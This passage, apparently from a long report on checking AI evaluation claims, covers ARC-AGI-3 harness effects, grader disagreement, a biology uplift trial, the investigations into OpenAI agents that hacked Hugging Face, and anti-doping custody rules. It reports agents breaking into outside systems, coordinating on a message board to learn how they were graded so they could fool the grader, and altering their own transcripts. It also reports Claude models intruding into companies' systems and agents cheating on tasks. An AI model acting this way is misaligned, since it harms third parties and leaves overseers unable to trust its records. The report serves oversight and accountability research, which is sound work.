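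OpenAI challenged that harness in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had officially scored 7.8%, and OpenAI's staff read some of its attempts to find out why. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and short notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

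OpenAI then tested the model on the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. This came close to a proper re-test, but OpenAI reports the score only for both settings together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also measured the history limit in tokens instead of characters, which it says makes little difference for these games.

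ARC Prize answered that a standardised approach without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair, according to The Decoder. It had originally worried that a custom harness would measure its builders' ingenuity. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-designed harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is a good reason to exclude harnesses built for particular games, but it applies less to OpenAI's settings, which are general features that any customer can use.

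When Astra launched on 3 September, ARC Prize published results from both set-ups. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses. The Provider Adapter harness adds the developer's tools for managing memory, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

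| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At the same level, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. With the Provider Adapter, Astra did well at every level, and the 99.9% run cost less than the 62.7% run ($18,817 compared with $26,098). The gap may narrow at higher effort because more reasoning per turn partly makes up for having to work out the game again after each action. That doesn't explain why Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort in the Standard harness. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, each score comes from a single run, so chance may have contributed.

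ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter score to show how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize expects a future artificial general intelligence to solve the games with the Standard harness, and did not claim that Astra was one. OpenAI recommends comparing models with its settings turned on because they match how people use its products. Both positions are reasonable, because someone choosing between models from different companies needs a common set-up, while the higher score is more useful to someone who wants to know what a customer could get out of Astra. Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities have to make the same choice.

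Comparing scores from the two harnesses is misleading, but OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed them side by side in a table, with 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote said that Astra had used OpenAI's harness, but not that the other two scores came from the standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's launch coverage repeated the comparison with Sol. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web also reports that a harness built by Nvidia enabled Claude Opus 5 to clear every level, so much of the apparent gap between Opus 5 and Astra may come from the harness.

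### Four ways to grade the same runs

Graders can disagree just as sharply when the model and the harness stay the same. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) examined this on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline and retail customers. It mainly tests capability, but also whether the agent follows rules. Im ran 90 tasks three times each for every combination of two models and four safeguard settings, which produced 2,160 episodes. Each episode covers one customer's request from start to finish.

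Four graders then judged every episode. The first was the benchmark's own scoring, which compared the final database and the agent's actions with a reference answer. The second was a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which read the transcript and decided whether the agent had succeeded, without a reference answer. The third was the same model with the company's policy document. The fourth was a simple program that checked only whether the agent had changed the database when the task required it and left it alone otherwise.

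In one episode, a customer asked the agent to cancel a booking. The airline's policy did not allow this, but the agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. The benchmark's scoring failed the episode because the database was wrong, and the simple program flagged an unexpected change, but the language model passed the episode.

Across all episodes, the language model without the policy agreed with the benchmark's scoring 56.2% of the time. The benchmark's scoring passed 53.4% of episodes, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed with it almost as often. Im's counts imply that the language model passed about 96%, including 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark's scoring failed. When the language model judged an episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so the disagreement was not random, and asking the same model again would not have exposed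 it. The simple program agreed with the benchmark's scoring on 76.1% of episodes and with the language model on 78.2%.

To find out which verdicts were right, two people labelled 120 episodes without seeing any grader's output. They judged separately whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the policy, and made the right decision about changing data. The percentages below are weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes.

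| Grader | Agreement with people on the task | Agreement on the data decision | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 81.8% | 75.8% | 0 |
| Simple program | 76.6% | 70.8% | 0 |
| Language model | 58.4% | 57.5% | 11 |
| Language model with policy | 62.2% | 60.0% | 11 |

The last column makes the simple program look better than it is. Im counted a change as forbidden when the task did not call for it and the people judged the decision wrong. The program flags every change the task did not call for, so it could not have missed any of the 11. The people found 53 wrong decisions about data in total, including changes with the wrong content. The program caught only 24 of those, while the benchmark's scoring caught 40. The language model's failure is more informative, because the definition did not prevent it from catching the forbidden changes.

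A stronger grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better, but it was stricter when it was given the policy. Without the policy, it passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes and wrongly failed 11 of the 55 episodes that people considered correct in every respect. With the policy, it caught all 11 forbidden changes but wrongly failed 40 of the 55 episodes. An evaluator that used it with the policy would conclude that the agents were much less reliable than people judged them to be.

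The human labels also have limits. One annotator was Im, and the other worked at the same organisation but had no part in designing the study. They disagreed on at least one label in 62 of the 120 episodes and settled their disagreements in a meeting. On policy compliance they initially agreed only 65% of the time, and no grader in the table matched their final labels better than a rule that called every episode compliant. On the other two questions, the main differences between graders remained when Im used only the labels on which both annotators had independently agreed.

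### What published transcripts would resolve

Outsiders can settle most disputes about grading if they have the transcripts. Im released the full records of the episodes, the code and the human labels, so anyone can try another grader or have new people label the same episodes. For a test like this one, outsiders also need the reference answers and a record of every change to the database, because a model can take a forbidden action that doesn't show in a polite conversation.

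For GPT-5.6 Sol, transcripts would let outsiders check each run that METR marked as cheating and look for cheating that it missed. Only a re-test on the same tasks with the loopholes closed would show how the model would have done without them. Publishing the transcripts would expose METR's private tasks to future training, and METR would presumably need OpenAI's permission to publish the chain of thought it received under a confidentiality agreement. METR could avoid most of both problems by instead publishing a table that lists each run's task length, task family and result, and whether METR marked the run as cheating. Outsiders could then recalculate all three horizons, though they would have to accept METR's judgement about which runs were cheating.

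Outsiders who disagree with METR's choice of curve can try others without transcripts, because METR publishes its raw data and analysis code. But only having more people attempt the tasks can reduce errors in the human times.

Transcripts can help explain a harness effect but cannot measure it. OpenAI read the model's attempts and found that its reasoning was being discarded, but it had to run the model again to learn how much that reasoning mattered. ARC Prize publishes its testing code and replays of each game, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the comparison on the public games. The replays are less useful for explaining Astra's 99.9%, because the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves is hidden even from ARC Prize.

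## The 2025 laboratory trial of AI help for novices in biology

A team with access to the model can usually repeat an automated test quickly, but studies with human participants are much harder to repeat. Some questions about dangerous capabilities need such studies, including whether a language model helps untrained people do laboratory work they could not otherwise do, an effect known as uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory test of uplift so far, a randomised trial run by the US nonprofit Active Site.

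### What the novices did

Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, came to a lab in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to an AI group, which had the internet and language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone received equipment, goals and safety training, but no laboratory instructions.

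The trial had five tasks: a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless stand-in virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence. Completing all three was the primary outcome, the result the team had chosen in advance to judge the trial by. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

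| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

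The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the design.

### Two analyses of the same results

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core sequence. If chance alone had divided those nine completions, the AI group would have had four or more about 76% of the time. The result is therefore no evidence that the models helped, but it is also not much evidence that they didn't, because with only nine completions the AI group would have needed at least eight for a statistically significant advantage. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

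The second analysis uses all five tasks. It is Bayesian, meaning that it combines the data with mild starting assumptions to give a probability for each possible size of effect. In outline, the model for each person and task is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ease of the task + skill of the person + effect of AI access on that task,

where p is the chance of success. The analysis treats the five effects as related, so each task's estimate borrows from the others. It then predicts the effect on a new task of the same general kind. Success would be 1.42 times as likely with AI access, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

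The two results are compatible because the first compares how many people finished the whole core sequence, while the second uses 765 individual results to estimate the effect on a typical single task. Neither result rules out a modest benefit or no benefit.

The Bayesian model also estimates a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for the core sequence, even though fewer people in the AI group completed it. If success on one task were unrelated to success on the others, multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks would give about 1.5 expected completions in the AI group and 0.9 in the internet group. The separate tasks therefore point to an advantage for the AI group. The actual counts were higher, at four in the AI group and five in the internet group, presumably because the same capable people tended to pass several tasks. The model includes individual skill for this reason, and it gives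 little weight to the difference of one completion between the groups.

The second analysis is more precise because it makes a stronger assumption, that results on one task are informative about the others. This is reasonable for some pairs of tasks, but how well someone measures liquids may be a poor guide to how well they assemble DNA. Participants also had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so the analysis may partly count one advantage twice.

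The team divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This result calls for similar caution because the steps are cumulative, so a group in which more people start a task tends to stay ahead at the later steps.

### What pre-registration added

The team registered its protocol before the participants began. It registered a detailed analysis plan after the start, but before the analysts knew who was in which group.

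This stopped the team from choosing its main result afterwards. Otherwise, it could have emphasised growing cells among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, where 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded (p = 0.025). But growing cells was one of four secondary tasks, and multiplying by four to allow for that raises the p-value to 0.10. Leaving out people who dropped out also weakens the protection that random assignment provides. Among all 153 participants, the p-value for growing cells was 0.059.

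The team replaced the planned significance test, which was unsuitable for so few completions, and after the trial ended it cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original. It made both changes before the groups were revealed, so it could not have chosen them to favour one group.

The team had not planned the Bayesian analysis in advance. They tried four versions, which gave broadly similar overall estimates, but the result still depends on the decision to combine the tasks. Repeating the trial with the same analysis registered beforehand would be a stronger test.

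Pre-registration could not make up for the low number of completions. The team had planned for completion rates of 19% and 40%, and a survey of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual completion rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

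### Why written tests gave higher estimates

Other studies from the same period found much more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to work on biology problems at a computer. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). In Anthropic's own test of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with PhDs scored about twice as well on a written virology task when they had the model. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little training develop biological weapons.

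The computer study scored answers to problems, while the laboratory trial scored physical samples, so their results don't conflict even though the computer study's interval lies just above the trial's interval for a typical task. A model may help someone write a good plan that the person then can't carry out. The developers' precautions don't conflict with the trial either, since a company can be unable to rule out a risk that a small trial failed to detect.

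Only a few small studies had tested uplift in a laboratory before. In one, Los Alamos National Laboratory split ten employees into two groups, one with ChatGPT o1 and the internet and the other with the internet alone. That study also found a positive but non-significant effect, though ten people are too few to confirm or contradict the larger trial.

Some of the gap between models and the novices using them appears even without laboratory work. On a test of virology troubleshooting, Hindustan Times reports average scores of 22% for experts, 28% for novices with language models, and 55% to 61% for the latest models alone. The novices may have used older models, but the difference suggests that they did not use them as well as they could have. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.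 Joe Torres, who worked on the trial, told the newspaper that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

### What the laboratory notebooks showed

Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the think tank RAND later examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to test how far wrong answers explained the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and Sanders, describes this re-analysis, which concentrated on the DNA task. In that task, participants had to choose the right pieces on a computer before assembling them by hand.

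The original analysis recorded that 60 people in the AI group requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most of the others failed because they lacked manual skill. But many people had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method, so only 29 could have succeeded at the hands-on stage. The success rate at that stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% if all 56 had used the right materials.

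This supports the view that bad advice was an important obstacle. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that models often gave wrong answers on this task. The 41% may overstate the novices' manual skill, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench. The counts cover only the AI group, so they do not change the comparison between the groups. The re-analysis was not fully independent, because SecureBio had developed the troubleshooting test and two of its staff who worked on the re-analysis had also advised on the trial or commented on the paper. High scores on that test had led people to expect more uplift.

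### Why a repeat is difficult

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found in earlier models and handle poorly written prompts better. This makes greater uplift plausible, but the comparison tests the models' advice rather than what novices can do with it. No team appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study.

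The trial cannot be repeated with the same participants because they are no longer novices, so a repeat needs new people. The original participants attended an average of 37 sessions each and spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory in total. In a post published by METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers puts the cost at $1.9 million, says that four people worked on it for over a year, and describes skilled staff as scarcer than money.

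A more precise repeat would have to be much larger. Suppose the internet group again had a completion rate of 6.6% and AI access doubled the odds, raising the rate to 12.3%. By the usual formula, the repeat would need about 320 people per group, more than four times the size of the original trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with the same one-sided test. At the original average of about $12,400 per person, that would cost nearly $8 million, though probably less because many of the costs are fixed. The organisers could instead choose easier tasks or allow more time, so that more people finish, but the results would be harder to compare with those of 2025.

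Safety also limits what a repeat can test. The trial needed approval from an ethics board and a biosafety committee, and its tasks used low-risk materials that did not combine into one working project. It left out obtaining supplies and setting up a laboratory. A repeat under the same precautions therefore could not show whether a novice could complete a dangerous project from start to finish.

AI models change faster than researchers can run such a trial. GPT-5 became available to the AI group on 7 August, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session. The trial used models without their safety filters, so a repeat with the original models would need all three developers to keep them running and provide that access again. If a repeat with newer models found a higher success rate, the cause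 might be better advice or participants who are more used to working with AI.

The post published by METR proposes running such trials twice a year, with several models in each, alongside faster automated tests for every release. Adding a model to a trial costs little, but dividing the same participants among more models would make each comparison less precise. The post also notes that the plan suits only releases a developer can reverse. If a later trial reveals a danger, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs itself, but it can't recall weights people have already downloaded.

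### What outsiders can check without a repeat

Hong and colleagues published the registration documents, the analysis plan, the analysis code and the program that assigned people to groups. The program used random numbers that NIST publishes at set times. The team had registered in advance which times it would use, so nobody could have tried several draws and kept a convenient one.

The paper's records of the models are less complete. It gives the model families and the dates when new ones arrived, but a name such as "Gemini 2.5 series" does not identify the exact version or show whether it changed during the eight weeks.

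Anyone can recalculate the primary result from the published counts. The Bayesian estimate requires each person's results on all five tasks, and the paper's data statement does not list that dataset. A table giving each participant's group and whether they passed each task would let researchers repeat the main Bayesian calculation or try a different model. It would contain no laboratory instructions. The transcripts and notebooks are more sensitive, but the team could share them privately with other qualified researchers, as the SecureBio and RAND re-analysis shows.

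## Access to the evidence: the inquiries into the Hugging Face intrusion

Outside researchers received the biology trial's records after the trial had ended. But when a model causes harm during a test, outsiders may need the records within days, while the developer is still investigating itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two reports on the agents' behaviour, both published on 26 August, relied on records that OpenAI held.

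OpenAI wrote one of the reports. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Since METR and Redwood wrote a single report, their agreement does not count as two findings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI had asked for their analysis and limited the dates it could cover. OpenAI also drew on the team's work for its own report, which the team did not see before publication.

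### Who held and selected the records

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the records | OpenAI | OpenAI; the team worked on its premises |
| Who selected them | OpenAI | OpenAI, at the end by a search similar to one the team had proposed |
| Material | OpenAI's own system logs and millions of training and test runs | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had improvised |
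| Time | More than five weeks | Six days, over three visits |
| Period covered | April to July 2026 | 26 June to 13 July, nearly all of it from 7 July |
| Redactions | OpenAI decided what to publish | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
| Payment | OpenAI, which also hired outside advisers | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |

The outside team could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems. It also could not run the unreleased research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated the model.

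OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. By the end of it, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the team drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the team could trace only three of those to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. It estimated that the first selection contained roughly 30% of the agent activity.

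OpenAI invited the team back twice. On the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, this time every one that matched a simple text search for the board's name. The team then traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in that set, and METR concluded that these agents were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The 95% confidence interval for 99 out of 100 runs from about 94.6% to almost 100%, so the sample supports a slightly weaker claim. The check also covers only the main board, so it would not reveal an agent that joined the attack without posting there.

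The larger set changed the findings. The team discovered only on its last visit that agents had altered parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. It also learned that a word it had taken for a stage of a project was the name of an agent that had been directing hundreds of others.

OpenAI limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chain of thought, compared with over 100 in the private version, and removed some numbers and details of method. The team states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR also admits that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced its drafting and its negotiations over redactions. It stands by its conclusions, but any investigator who needs a developer's invitation has an incentive to avoid discouraging developers, even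 if the investigator is unpaid.

### Where the two reports differ

| Question | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How large was the attack? | About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers |
| Which models took part? | About 95% the research model, 5% GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly the research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved |
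| What was the apparent motive? | Mainly to learn how the test would be graded | To find solutions to the test tasks |
| Did agents tamper with records? | They altered at least 96 transcripts | No attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see |
| How many tasks were impossible? | 30% to 40%, by the test authors' estimate | No model had ever solved 22% |

The figure of 700 comes from an automated count. GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and marked every agent that attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped to prepare the attack. An agent that briefly looked for a way in therefore counts the same as one that led the operation, and a stricter definition would give a smaller number.

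On motive, METR points out that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answers, but wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. Stealing an answer key would have gained them little, but details of the grader might have helped them fool it. OpenAI describes the episode as a familiar kind of cheating, in which models look for solutions online. Both accounts could be right about different agents or days, since the interest in Hugging Face began with one agent that wanted to see another model's attempts at similar tasks.

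METR's interpretation is better documented because METR quotes the agents' reasoning at length. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's report for including almost none of it. A fairer test would have people read the transcripts of 100 of the roughly 700 attackers, chosen at random, and note the reason each agent gave when it joined. A sample of that size would estimate how common each motive was to within about 10 percentage points.

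OpenAI's and the team's statements about tampering appear to conflict. OpenAI had supplied the 96 altered transcripts, about 7% of the team's set, though all the alterations the team found looked like small experiments. The statements could both be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different log from the one the team received, or if OpenAI meant only that no agent had changed an entry after it was written. The team found no such later changes either. Comparing the log OpenAI's graders and monitors read with the team's copy for those 96 runs would show which explanation is correct.

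The last row matters because, according to both reports, impossible tasks led agents to look for other ways to pass. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. If every recorded solution was genuine, at most 22% of the tasks can be impossible. Either the test's creators overestimated how many tasks are impossible, or some of the recorded solutions came from cheating.

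### Which findings outsiders checked

The outside team examined the message board and the transcripts itself, so its findings about the number of agents, their coordination, their reasoning and the order of events from 7 to 13 July rest on its own reading. But it relied on OpenAI's statements that the transcripts were unredacted, that the research model was not intended for release, and that nothing critical happened on the board between 26 June and 6 July. It saw only one transcript from before 6 July.

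The agreed terms left out unauthorised communication between agents during training, which had begun in May. They also left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and its planned remedies. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The team had no mandate to test this claim, which is important for judging whether the problem is fixed. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings.

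METR had asked for much more in July. It wanted outsiders to examine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, LessWrong's copy of the report, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

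In the separate reading, three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, even though it was one of the two models in the attack. It missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR could not rule out that it had been deliberately misleading. Another developer's open-weight model, running on OpenAI's machines, could repeat the searches without any transcript leaving OpenAI. A person could then read the transcripts on which the two models disagreed.

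### What a custody record would have added

The outside team re-analyzed records from a single source, OpenAI's logs. Where the two reports agree, it is less likely that either team misread the logs, but any gap or false entry in them would affect both reports. A replication would require another team to run the same kind of test on the same model in a secure environment, which became impossible once OpenAI deactivated the model.

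The closest thing to independent evidence came from Hugging Face, which had its own logs. OpenAI reports that an outside account used by its agents also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. The transcripts show the agents losing access on 13 July, the day Hugging Face says it shut them out. These matches support the link to OpenAI's agents and the date the attack ended, but they aren't evidence of why the agents did it.

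A chain-of-custody record would have filled several gaps, partly by requiring complete logs stored where the agents could not reach them. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, the day after agents gained control of the system that stored it. METR considers it unlikely that the agents changed the messages but cannot rule it out. Most of the transcripts were also missing some activity, and METR estimates that its data captured a little over 90% of what happened on the board.

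If OpenAI had copied and hashed the files in July and given the team the hashes, the team could have confirmed in August that nobody had changed the copies since. The hashes would not have shown whether an agent had altered a file before OpenAI copied it.

The transcripts had no time stamps for individual actions, so the team estimated them from clues such as dates in the agents' tool outputs. It tested this method by hiding known times and estimating them from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. An error that large could reverse the order of two agents' discoveries. Recording the time of each action as it happened would have avoided this.

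The record should also list every search used to select files, what each search left out, and what was lost. OpenAI told the team that replacing the message board's host system on 6 July had erased all earlier messages. But OpenAI also says it preserved the old system's storage when it took the system offline. The messages may therefore still exist, and they would show what agents were telling each other during the ten days for which the team had to rely on OpenAI's account.

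Giving the outside team its own copy of everything would make later changes easier to detect but would create another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator that keeps only hashes of the developer's files can still detect changes to them, and stolen hashes would reveal almost nothing.

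### The dismissals at OpenAI

Investigators also depend on staff who can explain the records. The outside team spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had assembled the data. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside team, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

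KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Korbak, only verbally and without details, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking intellectual property. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to it for work, and the IT department had not removed that access.

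OpenAI disputed that it had punished them for raising safety concerns. In a statement to NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, it said that all three had broken rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests that this work was part of OpenAI's complaint. Neither side has published evidence showing whether any disclosure broke a rule, and METR declined to comment.

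The three also wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, they asked the company to keep its promise to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access like an employee's, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

Written permission for each disclosure, with a log of who shared what, would give both sides a record to check in such a dispute. The record would also preserve knowledge that is otherwise lost when a contact leaves. If Korbak was the only person who remembered how OpenAI had built a dataset, a later investigator may be unable to find out.

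### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic agreed to broader terms for METR's inquiry into Anthropic's own incidents. In July, Anthropic had reported that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts showed Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this scan missed some transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while assembling records for METR, before METR had analysed any of the evidence, and found a fourth incident, from January.

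Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for eight weeks and can be extended, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, whereas OpenAI's terms had excluded most earlier and later events. Anthropic employees may also share confidential information with METR, and this explicit permission makes a dispute like the one at OpenAI less likely. In mid-October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic had given METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews.

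That access could help METR check Anthropic's second, much larger scan. An automated filter searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. But a scan that catches 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are a poor guide to how well the scan would find other kinds of incident.

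Reading unflagged transcripts at random would not help much. If METR read 3,000 of them and found no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 470,000 transcripts. METR could learn more by planting invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and counting how many the scan finds.

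## Sealed and split samples in anti-doping and chemical weapons inspection

In the Hugging Face inquiry, the outside team depended on records that the developer held and could not retest the main model. Two older testing systems don't leave the evidence with the party under suspicion. Anti-doping officials collect two sealed bottles of an athlete's urine so that a second test is possible. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, must use at least two laboratories whenever they send samples away for analysis.

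### The A and B bottles

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the rules for testing in most international sports. WADA's *International Standard for Testing and Investigations* (2020) aims to maintain "the integrity and identity" of each sample from the moment an official notifies the athlete until it reaches the laboratory.

The athlete provides at least 90 millilitres of urine while an official watches, then chooses a kit, divides the urine between bottles marked A and B, and seals both. The caps lock, so opening a bottle should leave visible damage. The laboratory receives the bottles' code number but not the athlete's name. Its staff record who handled each bottle and each portion taken from it, and when.

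The laboratory first opens only the A bottle. If a screening test suggests a banned substance, staff test a fresh portion from the same bottle to confirm it. The athlete can then request analysis of the B bottle and attend its opening or send a representative. The case goes ahead if the B result confirms the A result or if the athlete waives the B analysis. If B does not confirm A, the test counts as negative, and the authorities lift any provisional suspension based on it.

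The same laboratory normally tests both bottles with the same method, so the B analysis is closer to a re-run than to a replication. It can expose a mix-up or contamination of the A portion, but it would probably repeat a fault in the method. It also can't show whether the urine was contaminated before the athlete divided it. *RadSed-INT*, a 2026 protocol for measuring radioactivity in beach sediment, adopts anti-doping's A and B bottles and similarly distinguishes splitting one sample, which tests the laboratory's work, from collecting a second sample at the same spot, which shows how much the beach varies.

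Under WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021*, either WADA or the organisation that ordered the collection directs further analysis of a stored sample. Any other anti-doping organisation needs permission from one of them, and the laboratory cannot decide alone to reopen the sample.

### When a laboratory breaks the rules

Anti-doping tribunals presume that an accredited laboratory followed the rules on custody and analysis. If an athlete proves a breach, the anti-doping organisation must then prove that the breach did not cause the positive result.

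The Spanish cyclist Iñigo Landaluze tested positive for testosterone at a race in 2005. The laboratory standard then required different analysts for the A and B samples, but the same person had worked on both. In *UCI v Landaluce* (2006), the Court of Arbitration for Sport held that cycling's governing body had not proved that the breach was harmless, so Landaluze escaped a ban.

That decision did not establish that the positive result was wrong. WADA narrowed the rule in 2009, and an athlete must now show a breach that could reasonably have caused the finding. A result may therefore survive a missing signature but may not survive a gap in which someone could have switched the bottles. Laboratories can also face penalties. Doping.nl's summary of the 2021 laboratory standard lists restrictions on testing and the suspension or loss of accreditation.

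### How inspectors divide a chemical sample

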